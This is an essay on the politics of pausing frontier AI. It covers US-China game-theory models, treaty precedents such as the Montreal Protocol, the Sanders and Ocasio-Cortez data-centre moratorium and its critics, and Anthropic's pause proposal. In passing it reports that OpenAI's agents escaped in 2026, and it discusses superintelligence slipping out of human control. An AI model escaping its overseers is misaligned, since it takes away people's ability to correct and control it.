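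In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To Beijing, that looks like a plan to slow China more than the United States, so this reply was easy to make. It is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally.

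Chinese officials do express concern about the risks. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, visiting Washington later in September, said AI must develop under human control. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step limits what anyone may build, but a pause would need both governments to be talking to each other about AI.

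Many other governments care most about access to AI. The first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, had "safety" in its name, but India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. One of its seven working groups covered safety, while others covered sharing AI resources, economic growth and social inclusion. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration with the same emphasis. A government with little AI of its own could easily see a pause as a way for two rich powers to keep their lead.

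| Motive | Governments that express it | Effect of a global pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that a rival will get ahead | United States, China | Mostly removes it, if inspections work |
| Wish to dominate | United States | Preserves the present lead but stops it growing |
| Wish for cures and growth | Nearly all | Delays whatever needs stronger models |
| Wish for a fair share of AI | India, China, many poorer countries | Could satisfy it in part, by sharing existing models |

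### Why restraint can be the best reply to restraint

People often describe the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic, and gives an example. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the survivors live in a world order somewhere between the one you would create and the one your rival would.

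Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a world led by your country 100, a world led by your rival 50, and the compromise 75. These values are illustrative, since Carlsmith does not assign any. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the value you can expect on average.

| Your choice | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 35 | 50 |
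| Hold back | 20 | 67.5 |

If your rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because 35 is better than 20. If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back, because rushing would get you a world you prefer but with five times the chance of extinction. Your rival is in the same position, so once both countries hold back, neither gains by breaking away. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for a hare if they doubt each other.

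The benefits lost to delay would have to be very large to change this result. Mutual restraint is worth 67.5 and breaking away is worth 50, so a pause could reduce the value of the future by a quarter and still be worth keeping. A country that expects to last for centuries would lose much less than that by waiting a few years for a cancer drug.

Hatred of the rival weakens the case for restraint more. If you think a world led by your rival would be no better than extinction, the compromise is worth only 50 to you. Mutual restraint then gives you 45, so rushing is the better choice. With these values, restraint stops being the better choice when you value a world led by the rival at less than about a ninth of a world led by you.

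Disbelief in the danger has the same effect. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% whatever happens would expect a payoff of 98 from rushing while the rival held back, and 73.5 from mutual restraint. Trump's remark about things that "won't happen" suggests such a belief. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a leader might rush regardless, and might not want a deal even if the other side were certain to keep it.

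In a stag hunt, a government that expects its rival to cheat has a good reason to cheat first. A leader who says the other side will never stop therefore makes it a little more likely that neither side will stop.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out the conditions more generally. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral, but anyone can check the algebra. Each of two states chooses to race or to pause, and then receives one of three payoffs:

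- **Safe win:** 1 for the state that gets superintelligence first.
- **Safe loss:** 1 − W for the other state. W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- **Catastrophe:** −C for both. C can be greater than 1, because losing control could be worse than winning is good.

A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes none. If the rival is pausing, a state does better by pausing too when

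C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

Here s, the chance that a state avoids catastrophe if it races and wins, is 0.85. The rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy is q, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, the state slightly ahead almost always wins.

The formula and its counterpart for a racing rival give these thresholds for two equally capable states.

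| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C of at least 0.8 | C of at least 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values they are in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

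Inequality between states creates another problem, because the weaker state has more to gain from cheating. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same policy, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1.4, but the weaker state will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. The leader therefore needs a deal that satisfies the weaker state more than the weaker state needs one that satisfies the leader.

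A government that believes the most extravagant promises about cures and growth is harder to persuade to pause, provided it expects the winner to keep the gains. In the model, C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. If a leader expects twice the benefit from AI but thinks catastrophe no worse than before, C falls by half. In the first row, two equal states could keep a mutual pause at C = 2 but would race at C = 1.

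Gains that everyone would share have the opposite effect. Suppose a safe win produces a benefit b that both states receive whoever wins, such as a cure that spreads everywhere, and a prize w that only the winner gets. With equal states and σ = 0.1, the formula implies that a mutual pause holds if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.6w − b. The pause is harder to keep when the prize is bigger, but a bigger shared benefit helps, because a state that pauses still receives it and a catastrophe would destroy it. This is a good argument for promising in advance to share what AI produces.

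The model assumes that two states that pause still reach superintelligence safely and get its full benefits without delay, but in reality they would have to wait. In the model, a state that races alone against an equal wins about 82% of the time, so it creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. As a rough correction for the delay, if only the shared benefit were at stake, pausing would still be better as long as the delay reduced that benefit's value by less than about 12%. A short pause could easily meet this condition, but a pause of several decades might not.

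Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite the 2023 summit in Britain, the American executive order on AI safety from the same year, and the new safety institutes. This evidence is dated, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and later summits gave safety less attention. The incidents of 2026 may have reversed the trend, but the accord suggests they have not yet changed American policy much.

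The researchers accept that a real government is not a single player. A president who will leave office in two years may care more about this year's growth than about the country's long-term interest, even if the formula implies otherwise.

### Dependence raises the price

Governments may also want more in return for a pause the longer they wait. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who opposed a pause in 2023) lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI. One is public dependence on AI, which he thinks would be difficult to reverse.

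As businesses, armies and households rely more on AI, people notice more of what they would lose in a pause. Investors build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Some people grow attached to AI companions, and others credit AI with a medical breakthrough or hope for one. People can also count benefits that companies have promised but not yet delivered among the losses. Peter Barnett thinks the risks of continuing AI development would probably still outweigh these losses, but the losses are easier to see. He adds that lost jobs and misuse could lead people to favour a pause instead.

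He suggests letting existing models keep running, as his institute's draft agreement would. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting much stronger models would still lose money, so businesses might oppose a pause in 2030 more fiercely than a pause now.

Keeping models running also depends on inspection. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a few. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre was running existing models for customers and not training new ones. Peter Barnett writes that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors check that they were off. People would then lose the AI they already had.

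*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a promising way to block big training runs while keeping existing AI services available. Inspectors could restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 per group. Each group could still send text to customers but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that a big training run requires. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit the sites. Most of the other methods the paper examines need years of development. A government that wants its hospitals to keep their AI during a pause has a good reason to pay for that development now.

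### Reactors in exchange for renouncing the bomb

Governments have traded restraint for benefits before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members agreed to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament.

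Some of the benefits were real and had little to do with electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poorer countries set up radiotherapy for cancer, breed new crop varieties with radiation and, on Zanzibar, wipe out the tsetse fly by releasing sterile males. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much Article IV contributed to this, because many members never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one.

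The bargain also helped some countries get closer to a weapon. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iran, a member, has long cited Article IV to defend enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received help with civilian nuclear programmes were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats.

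This problem would be worse for an AI treaty. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel is well below weapons grade. They have no comparable way to distinguish a model good enough to find drugs from one good enough to design toxins.

### Inhalers and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the more encouraging precedent. It phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and every country eventually joined.

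The Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemptions preserved benefits that people could not yet get any other way. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes by 1996, but many people with asthma depended on inhalers that used them. A government could apply for an exemption if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative existed. An expert panel reviewed each application, and the treaty's members then approved a fixed quantity for a limited time. Patients could keep using CFC inhalers while companies developed alternatives, and the inhaler exemptions ended in the mid-2010s.

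The protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover the added cost of switching. China and India had stayed out because they wanted money and technology first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, which is very little for a treaty that protects everyone from ultraviolet radiation.

Members of the Montreal Protocol used threats as well as payments, restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Cheating still occurred. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

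### What an AI treaty could share

Members of an AI treaty could share several things during a pause and after it:

- **Access to existing models**, at low prices and through monitored data centres. If members shared copies instead, they could never take them back.
- **Specialised systems**, such as the weather models behind India's monsoon forecasts.
- **Money to use them**, for electricity, training, local data and clinical trials.
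- **A claim on later gains**, so that when inspectors approve a stronger model, every member can use it on the same terms.

Existing proposals cover parts of this list, though mostly for other purposes. At the New Delhi summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries use AI, while Anthropic raised 27 times that amount in a single share sale. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who studies AI governance, proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate AI for safety, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. Carlsmith discusses Amodei's plan from the same year for a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into its system. China offers open models, which anyone can download, and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with an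 emphasis on developing countries.

None of these offers was designed to compensate governments for a full pause. Under the American plans, democracies would keep developing AI and share the results with their allies. China's free open models also work against a pause, because each stronger release makes more capabilities available that no one can later withdraw.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody knows of a safe substitute for a more capable general-purpose model. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of Roussel's co-authors, hopes that "tool AI", which avoids combining high ability with generality and autonomy, could deliver many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be harsher than such plans suggest.

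Exemptions are also riskier for AI than they were for CFCs. An inhaler released a few grams of CFC, so exempting inhalers did a small, predictable amount of harm. Exempting one very powerful model for cancer research could create all of the danger the treaty was supposed to prevent.

The third difference is who would have to be compensated. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries that could not afford to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI pause depends above all on the United States and China, and neither needs a subsidy to buy access to chatbots. China would probably want the United States to lift its restrictions on chips. But a country would need chips to break out of a pause quickly, so the United States could safely offer them only for data centres that inspectors could monitor. China might see those inspectors as another form of American control.

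The United States would give up the most, because it has the lead and its companies expect most of the profits. Other countries could offer it a verified halt in China and continued income from the models its companies already sell. That could be a good deal for a president who feared losing control of AI, but one who didn't would be giving up a race he thought he was winning, and perhaps paying into the fund as well.

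Benefit-sharing would probably do most to win over other governments. Peter Barnett warns that a few countries with large numbers of unmonitored chips could make a pause unworkable. A country that hosts data centres but builds no frontier models has little to lose by joining a pause. Cheap and reliable access to existing AI might well persuade it to let inspectors in.

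## Whether asking for a broad ban costs credibility

Officials and voters may stop listening to campaigners who ask for a ban if the demand seems absurd. The campaigners may also damage milder proposals if opponents can present every safety test as a step towards the ban. If the ban becomes law, exemptions, evasion and repeal may undermine it, which would make the next warning harder to believe. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a group can ruin its own reputation and still make more moderate groups look sensible, and a demand that sounds extreme can produce a law that lasts for decades.

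### A bill that moderates rushed to condemn

The main test case is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. It would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards made AI safe, gave workers a share of its gains and kept it from raising electricity prices or harming the environment. To keep the industry from moving abroad, it would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The idea already had local support. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 100 communities had enacted their own moratoria, and 12 states were considering one.

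Days later, Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". Leicht, who works on international AI policy, addresses people who would pay almost any price to prevent a catastrophe, and tries to convince them that campaigning for a pause makes one more likely. The argument runs like this:

1. **The support comes from the edges.** Left-wing Democrats wrote the bill, and the Republican Josh Hawley, a populist senator, expressed sympathy with their concerns. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and earlier ideas that united such people, like a cap on credit-card interest, got nowhere.
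2. **Moderates gain by attacking it.** A senator who wants to regulate AI without seeming hostile to technology can show this most cheaply by condemning the moratorium.
3. **If it passed anyway, safety advocates would not control the details.** People worried about jobs, electricity bills or the power of big technology companies have larger constituencies and better lobbyists.
4. **Those allies would not wait for a treaty.** Politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass a national pause and leave the international part for later.
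5. **A pause in one country would backfire.** Chips, money and researchers would regroup abroad, perhaps under an authoritarian government. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to join could become a haven for AI companies.

Leicht's position depends on the belief that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. In this view, competing private companies lead it, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of chips prevents sudden leaps. Leicht does not want to risk disrupting these conditions. Someone who thinks the present path leads to disaster will not share that reluctance, but could still accept the five steps.

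The point about moderates has the best evidence. Within hours, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had denounced the bill, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First". But Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal* also quotes Fetterman as saying that the country could put "appropriate guardrails in place" without letting China win. By rejecting a ban and endorsing guardrails in the same post, he moved, at least in words, to where supporters of safety standards want him. He may have mentioned guardrails only to soften his refusal, and no vote has tested whether he would support them.

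Some evidence also suggests that catastrophic risk gets lost when politicians argue for a broad ban. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026), an Associated Press report, summarized the bill's safeguards as protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Ocasio-Cortez's statement began with government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, and she used it again on 24 June (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A voter could support the bill for these reasons without ever having thought about losing control of AI.

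The coalition has won before, when it only had to block a measure. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Senators could reject that clause for different reasons, but to pass a moratorium they would have to agree on what it covers and when it ends.

The last step of Leicht's argument is the weakest. In climate policy, a carbon tax at half the rate activists want still reduces emissions, so a movement that asks for too much can accept part of it. Leicht thinks AI is different because half a pause is worse than none. But legislators who weaken a pause bill could replace the pause with safety tests, audits or whistleblower protections, which are the measures Leicht wants. A one-country pause is a real danger only if the bill loses its international part but stays strict, and the senators best placed to weaken it object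 to that strictness.

### Six months later

Campaigners usually reply to this criticism that they do not expect to get everything they ask for. Their argument relies on the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without seeming extreme. On this view, somebody has to propose stopping AI before anybody can safely propose slowing it. Leicht accepts that movements sometimes work this way, but argued in March that this one could not, because it had no moderate wing to benefit. Warner and Fetterman rejected the whole idea of a pause rather than proposing a gentler one.

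In September, less than six months after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, Amodei took a more moderate position by calling for slower progress, and the heads of other large AI companies joined him. The order of events is poor evidence that the bill influenced them.

Several of these people had said similar things before there was a bill, and the press release announcing the bill quotes them. In December 2025 Elon Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Hassabis offered conditional support for a pause in January, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Sanders cited the company heads as support for his proposal, so they may have influenced him.

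Between March and September, AI also began to speed up its own development, OpenAI's agents escaped, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down. Amodei gave the first two as his reasons. The same growing alarm could have moved Sanders early and the companies later, without either influencing the other. To show that the bill mattered, someone would need more direct evidence, such as company emails that discuss the threat of a moratorium, or a legislator who admits offering a milder bill because of it.

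The sequence of events does count against a strong version of the claim that milder measures lose credibility by association with a ban. If that were so, they should have struggled after the call for a moratorium. Instead, two governors with presidential ambitions took up AI regulation, six companies signed an accord with a president who dislikes regulating them, and a state senator in California proposed a cap on AI research. These measures might have gone further if nobody had mentioned a ban, but the call for one did not make it embarrassing to talk about slowing AI.

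Leicht later argued for pacing on the grounds that a little slowing now could prevent a harsh crackdown. That argument depends on the people he criticises, because a technology company has reason to heed the warning only if somebody might really impose the crackdown.

### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

Researchers have studied this question mostly in other movements. They use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's most demanding wing affects support for its moderate wing. The effect could be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by contrast, or negative, if the public judges the whole movement by its most alarming members.

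Historical cases cannot easily show which is more common. Activists may turn to radical methods because the moderates are already winning, which would make it look as if the radicals had caused the success. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore used two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in total. The experiments varied demands and tactics separately, which makes them useful here.

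Each participant read about two groups. The researchers gave the first group either a moderate or an extreme demand, and either peaceful or extreme tactics, which made four versions. In the animal-rights experiment, the moderate demand was for better farm conditions and less meat-eating, and the extreme demand was for an end to using animals for food. In the climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the extreme demand was to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Peaceful groups held marches and teach-ins. Groups with extreme tactics blocked traffic and threw animal blood, or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

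Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The table gives the averages, which are on a different scale in each experiment.

| What participants first read about | Support for the moderate animal-rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Extreme demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
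| Moderate demand, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Extreme demand, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Extreme tactics raised support for the moderates by about four points out of 100 in the climate experiment and by a similarly small amount in the other. Extreme demands did not reliably change that support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to the goals they announce.

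A campaign for a global pause resembles the case in the second row, since it makes a very large demand, mostly by peaceful means. That row's result counts equally against the hope that the demand will help safety standards and the fear that it will cause them to fail.

In the animal-rights experiment, average support for the group making the demand was 4.46 when the demand was moderate and 2.53 when it was extreme. Extreme tactics reduced the group's support by only about half as much. So there is good evidence that asking for too much can reduce support for the campaigners who do it, but much less evidence that it hurts anyone else.

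But it matters who finds a demand extreme. Hardly anyone wants to abolish meat, whereas about two-thirds of Americans approve of a pause on advanced AI when pollsters describe one on its own, so voters may not punish campaigners for demanding it. Senators, donors and officials seem to find the idea much more extreme than voters do, and no experiment has measured how they react.

Other survey experiments asked Americans about policies instead of activist groups, and these did find an effect of extreme demands. Adding an extreme option to a list made the milder option on the same side look more centrist and gain support. The format may explain the difference, because people comparing policies on a page have to think about the demands, while people reading about protesters may mainly remember what the protesters did.

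Simpson and colleagues also point out that their method favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were really the same, which political opponents routinely do.

Two later experiments on climate protest show that whether radicals help moderates depends on the circumstances. *They're going too far* reports that, among 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical wing increased support for a moderate group only if that group distanced itself from the radicals rather than endorsing them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which studied 8,001 people in France, found no benefit to moderates. It also found that blocking transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for climate policies, including a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies,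 and that more extreme actions did more harm.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found that radicals can either help or harm moderates, with few cases of no effect. Harm seemed more likely when the radicals were violent. Moderates could benefit even if the public did not like the radicals, as long as people could understand the radicals' concerns and did not think they had crossed a moral line.

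Most of this research is about tactics, so it bears more on how AI campaigners behave than on how much they ask for. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, another campaign group, condemned violence. If the research on climate protest carries over, an actual attack would damage the cause more than bills for a total ban would.

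### What AI campaigners have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether demanding an AI ban raises or lowers support for milder rules. Researchers have tested messages instead, and their results are a problem for advocates of a broad ban.

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It gave them time to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This fits the results of message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which harms closer to people's own lives did better.

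The risk of extinction is the main reason for stopping every improvement to general-purpose models. Job losses call for other measures, such as retraining, taxes or limits on automation, and harm to children calls for age checks and safer chatbots. Campaigners can therefore focus on extinction and win few supporters, or focus on jobs and build a large movement that may be satisfied by a law on jobs. Leicht has a similar fear about the data-centre coalition, and there is now better evidence for it than he had in March.

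Public campaigns may still be useful. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research which found that American campaigns over civil rights, climate and guns often pushed an issue onto the political agenda. Controlling what legislators then do with the issue is harder.

### Europe's halt on new GM crops

Past bans can show what happens after campaigners win a broad restriction. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* treats the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s as a possible model for AI campaigners. The protests followed the BSE crisis, in which British officials assured the public that beef was safe and later had to admit that it could probably give people a fatal brain disease.

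From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops, because enough governments refused to approve any until there were rules for labelling GM food and tracing its origin. No law imposed the halt. The rules came into force in April 2004, and the next month the European Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

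The halt officially lasted less than six years, but in practice it has never really ended. Companies have brought hardly any new GM crops to European fields since 2004, and when the EU let each country ban cultivation in 2015, more than half did. Opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters by about three to one in 2010, according to a Europe-wide survey that Gaskell and colleagues analysed. This case counts against expecting a broad restriction to fade once protests end.

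Europe's restrictions on GM crops lasted partly because Europeans gave up so little. The early GM crops resisted insects or weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies but had no obvious benefit for shoppers. Europe's livestock farmers wanted cheap GM feed, and they could still import it. The EU buys roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, most of it from GM plants grown in the Americas. Allowing these imports probably made the restrictions stronger, because livestock farmers, who had the most reason to fight them, didn't need to.

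The people who may have lost the most lived outside Europe. Golden Rice is a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors described it in 2000, when vitamin A deficiency was blinding an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom died within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that people in India alone had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay in about a decade. In a 2016 letter, more than 100 Nobel laureates attacked Greenpeace for opposing the rice and asked how many people had to die before the world called this a "crime against humanity".

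That is the moral claim against an AI pause almost word for word, and the dispute about it shows how hard such claims are to check. Stone and Glover (2016) found little evidence that activists had delayed Golden Rice. In their account, the rice was not ready because breeders were still struggling to make it yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew. Children could also get vitamin A from capsules, which many countries distribute. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow Golden Rice in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after activists sued. So opponents did eventually block the rice, but for most of the previous twenty years it may not have been ready to grow anyway.

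European policy may have discouraged Asian governments that sold food to Europe from allowing Golden Rice, though it did not forbid them to. Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly to protect its exports. The harm to hungry Zambians and Filipino children had almost no effect on European policy, because they could not vote in European elections.

In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many plants made with gene editing, a newer technology, from most of the GM requirements. The lost benefits played a part, since supporters argued that Europe was missing out on crops that need less pesticide or survive drought. That argument took 27 years to succeed, and it succeeded for gene editing, which many people regard as different from genetic modification.

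### Germany's nuclear exit

German governments changed their nuclear power policy more than once. A centre-left government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to close the country's reactors over about two decades. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government gave the reactors an average of 12 more years. The Fukushima accident a few months later led to the three-month moratorium that Matthew Barnett cites as a warning. In June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

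The harm began immediately, but few people noticed it. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power stations to estimate what would have happened if Germany's reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it the value of lives lost to air pollution. A 2019 version of their study put the deaths at about 1,100 a year. These estimates depend on the number of deaths attributed to a given amount of soot and the value placed on a life. By the usual count, the Fukushima accident led to about 2,300 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation and the stress it caused. At 1,100 deaths a year, closing the reactors would have caused more deaths than the accident in a little over two years.

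Those deaths did not turn the public against the policy. Nobody could attribute a particular patient's death to a closed reactor. Opinion moved in 2022, when Russia cut gas deliveries and energy bills soared. In an August poll for the broadcaster ARD, about eight in ten Germans wanted the last three reactors to run beyond the end of that year. The government kept them open for another three and a half months, until 15 April 2023. By then, 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

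Germany's nuclear exit kept broad support for about eleven years after Fukushima, then lost it within months once households felt the cost. The exit continued even though a majority favoured nuclear power in 2023. By then there was almost nothing left to save, because operators had begun to dismantle the older plants, staff had left and the companies did not want to restart. An AI pause would be easier to reverse in this respect, because a company can store a model on a few drives and return to it years later.

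These cases weaken the claim that lost benefits make a pause politically impossible. Both restrictions did real harm, probably including thousands of deaths in Germany, yet voters tolerated them for a decade or more. They accepted losses that were hidden or fell on foreigners, and changed their minds over a loss they saw in their monthly bills. People would also notice a fall in the value of their pensions, so it could end a pause much sooner than the loss of a cancer drug that nobody has discovered.

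Europe's restrictions on GM crops and Germany's nuclear phase-out are less reassuring about evasion. Europe went on eating meat from animals raised on GM soya, and Germany imported electricity, some of it from French reactors. This did not defeat either policy, because a GM crop in Argentina does not contaminate a field in Bavaria, and a reactor in France is farther away than one in Germany. The AI equivalent would be Americans using Chinese models that had overtaken their own. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be as dangerous to Americans if it were built in Shenzhen as in San Francisco, so a pause in the US alone could leave most of the danger in place even if its supporters considered it a victory. For the same reason, a treaty could not exempt a frontier model as safely as Europe exempted imported soya. This danger is the best reason to take the warning about a one-country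 pause seriously, even for someone who rejects the rest of Leicht's argument.

### A pause proposed before a share sale

Credibility depends on who is asking as well as on what they ask for. In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, raised the possibility of a global pause. Most of the piece is evidence that AI is taking over AI development. Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it adopted, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity.

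They are careful in what they say about a pause. They would like developers to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" their most advanced work. They argue that a pause would be meaningful only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on each other. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They expect Anthropic would join such a system if it existed. They think a company that stopped alone would accomplish much less, because it would only change who was in the lead.

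Many people heard the simpler message that Anthropic wanted a global pause. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging one. A spokesperson then told Business Insider that the company was not calling for a pause and only wanted the means to carry one out, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Anthropic drew the opposition that comes with demanding a pause but gained little of the support, because people who wanted one could see that it had made no commitment.

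The timing made things worse. Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its share sale the week before, at a time when investors valued it at $965 billion. Critics drew several different conclusions:

- **Advertising.** The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO". A product that might threaten humanity sounds like a powerful one.
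- **Protecting a lead.** The economist Francesco Bianchi found it convenient that a market leader should ask to freeze the status quo.
- **Shutting out rivals.** The economist Luis Garicano suspected that frontier companies want governments to restrict open models, which threaten their profits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", a charge that the company rejects.

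These charges cannot all be right in their strong forms. A company that expected a real pause would be a worse investment, because its valuation depends on models it has not yet built. The charge of advertising makes sense only if Anthropic thought no pause would happen, whereas protecting a lead makes sense only if it thought one might. But the critics can damage Anthropic's credibility without agreeing on a motive, because a listener who has heard three reasons for suspicion may not check whether they are consistent.

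The suspicion also reached China, whose cooperation a global pause would need. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) mentions the filing in its second paragraph. A Chinese official who already believed that American warnings are a commercial or strategic trick would have found support there.

A financial motive would not weaken Favaro and Clark's case for being able to verify a pause. They also wrote that society should expect major changes even if models never got any better, which a company about to ask investors to pay for future models had little reason to mention. Their example was a project in which one Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks. This supports the claim that people could gain a great deal from existing models during a pause.

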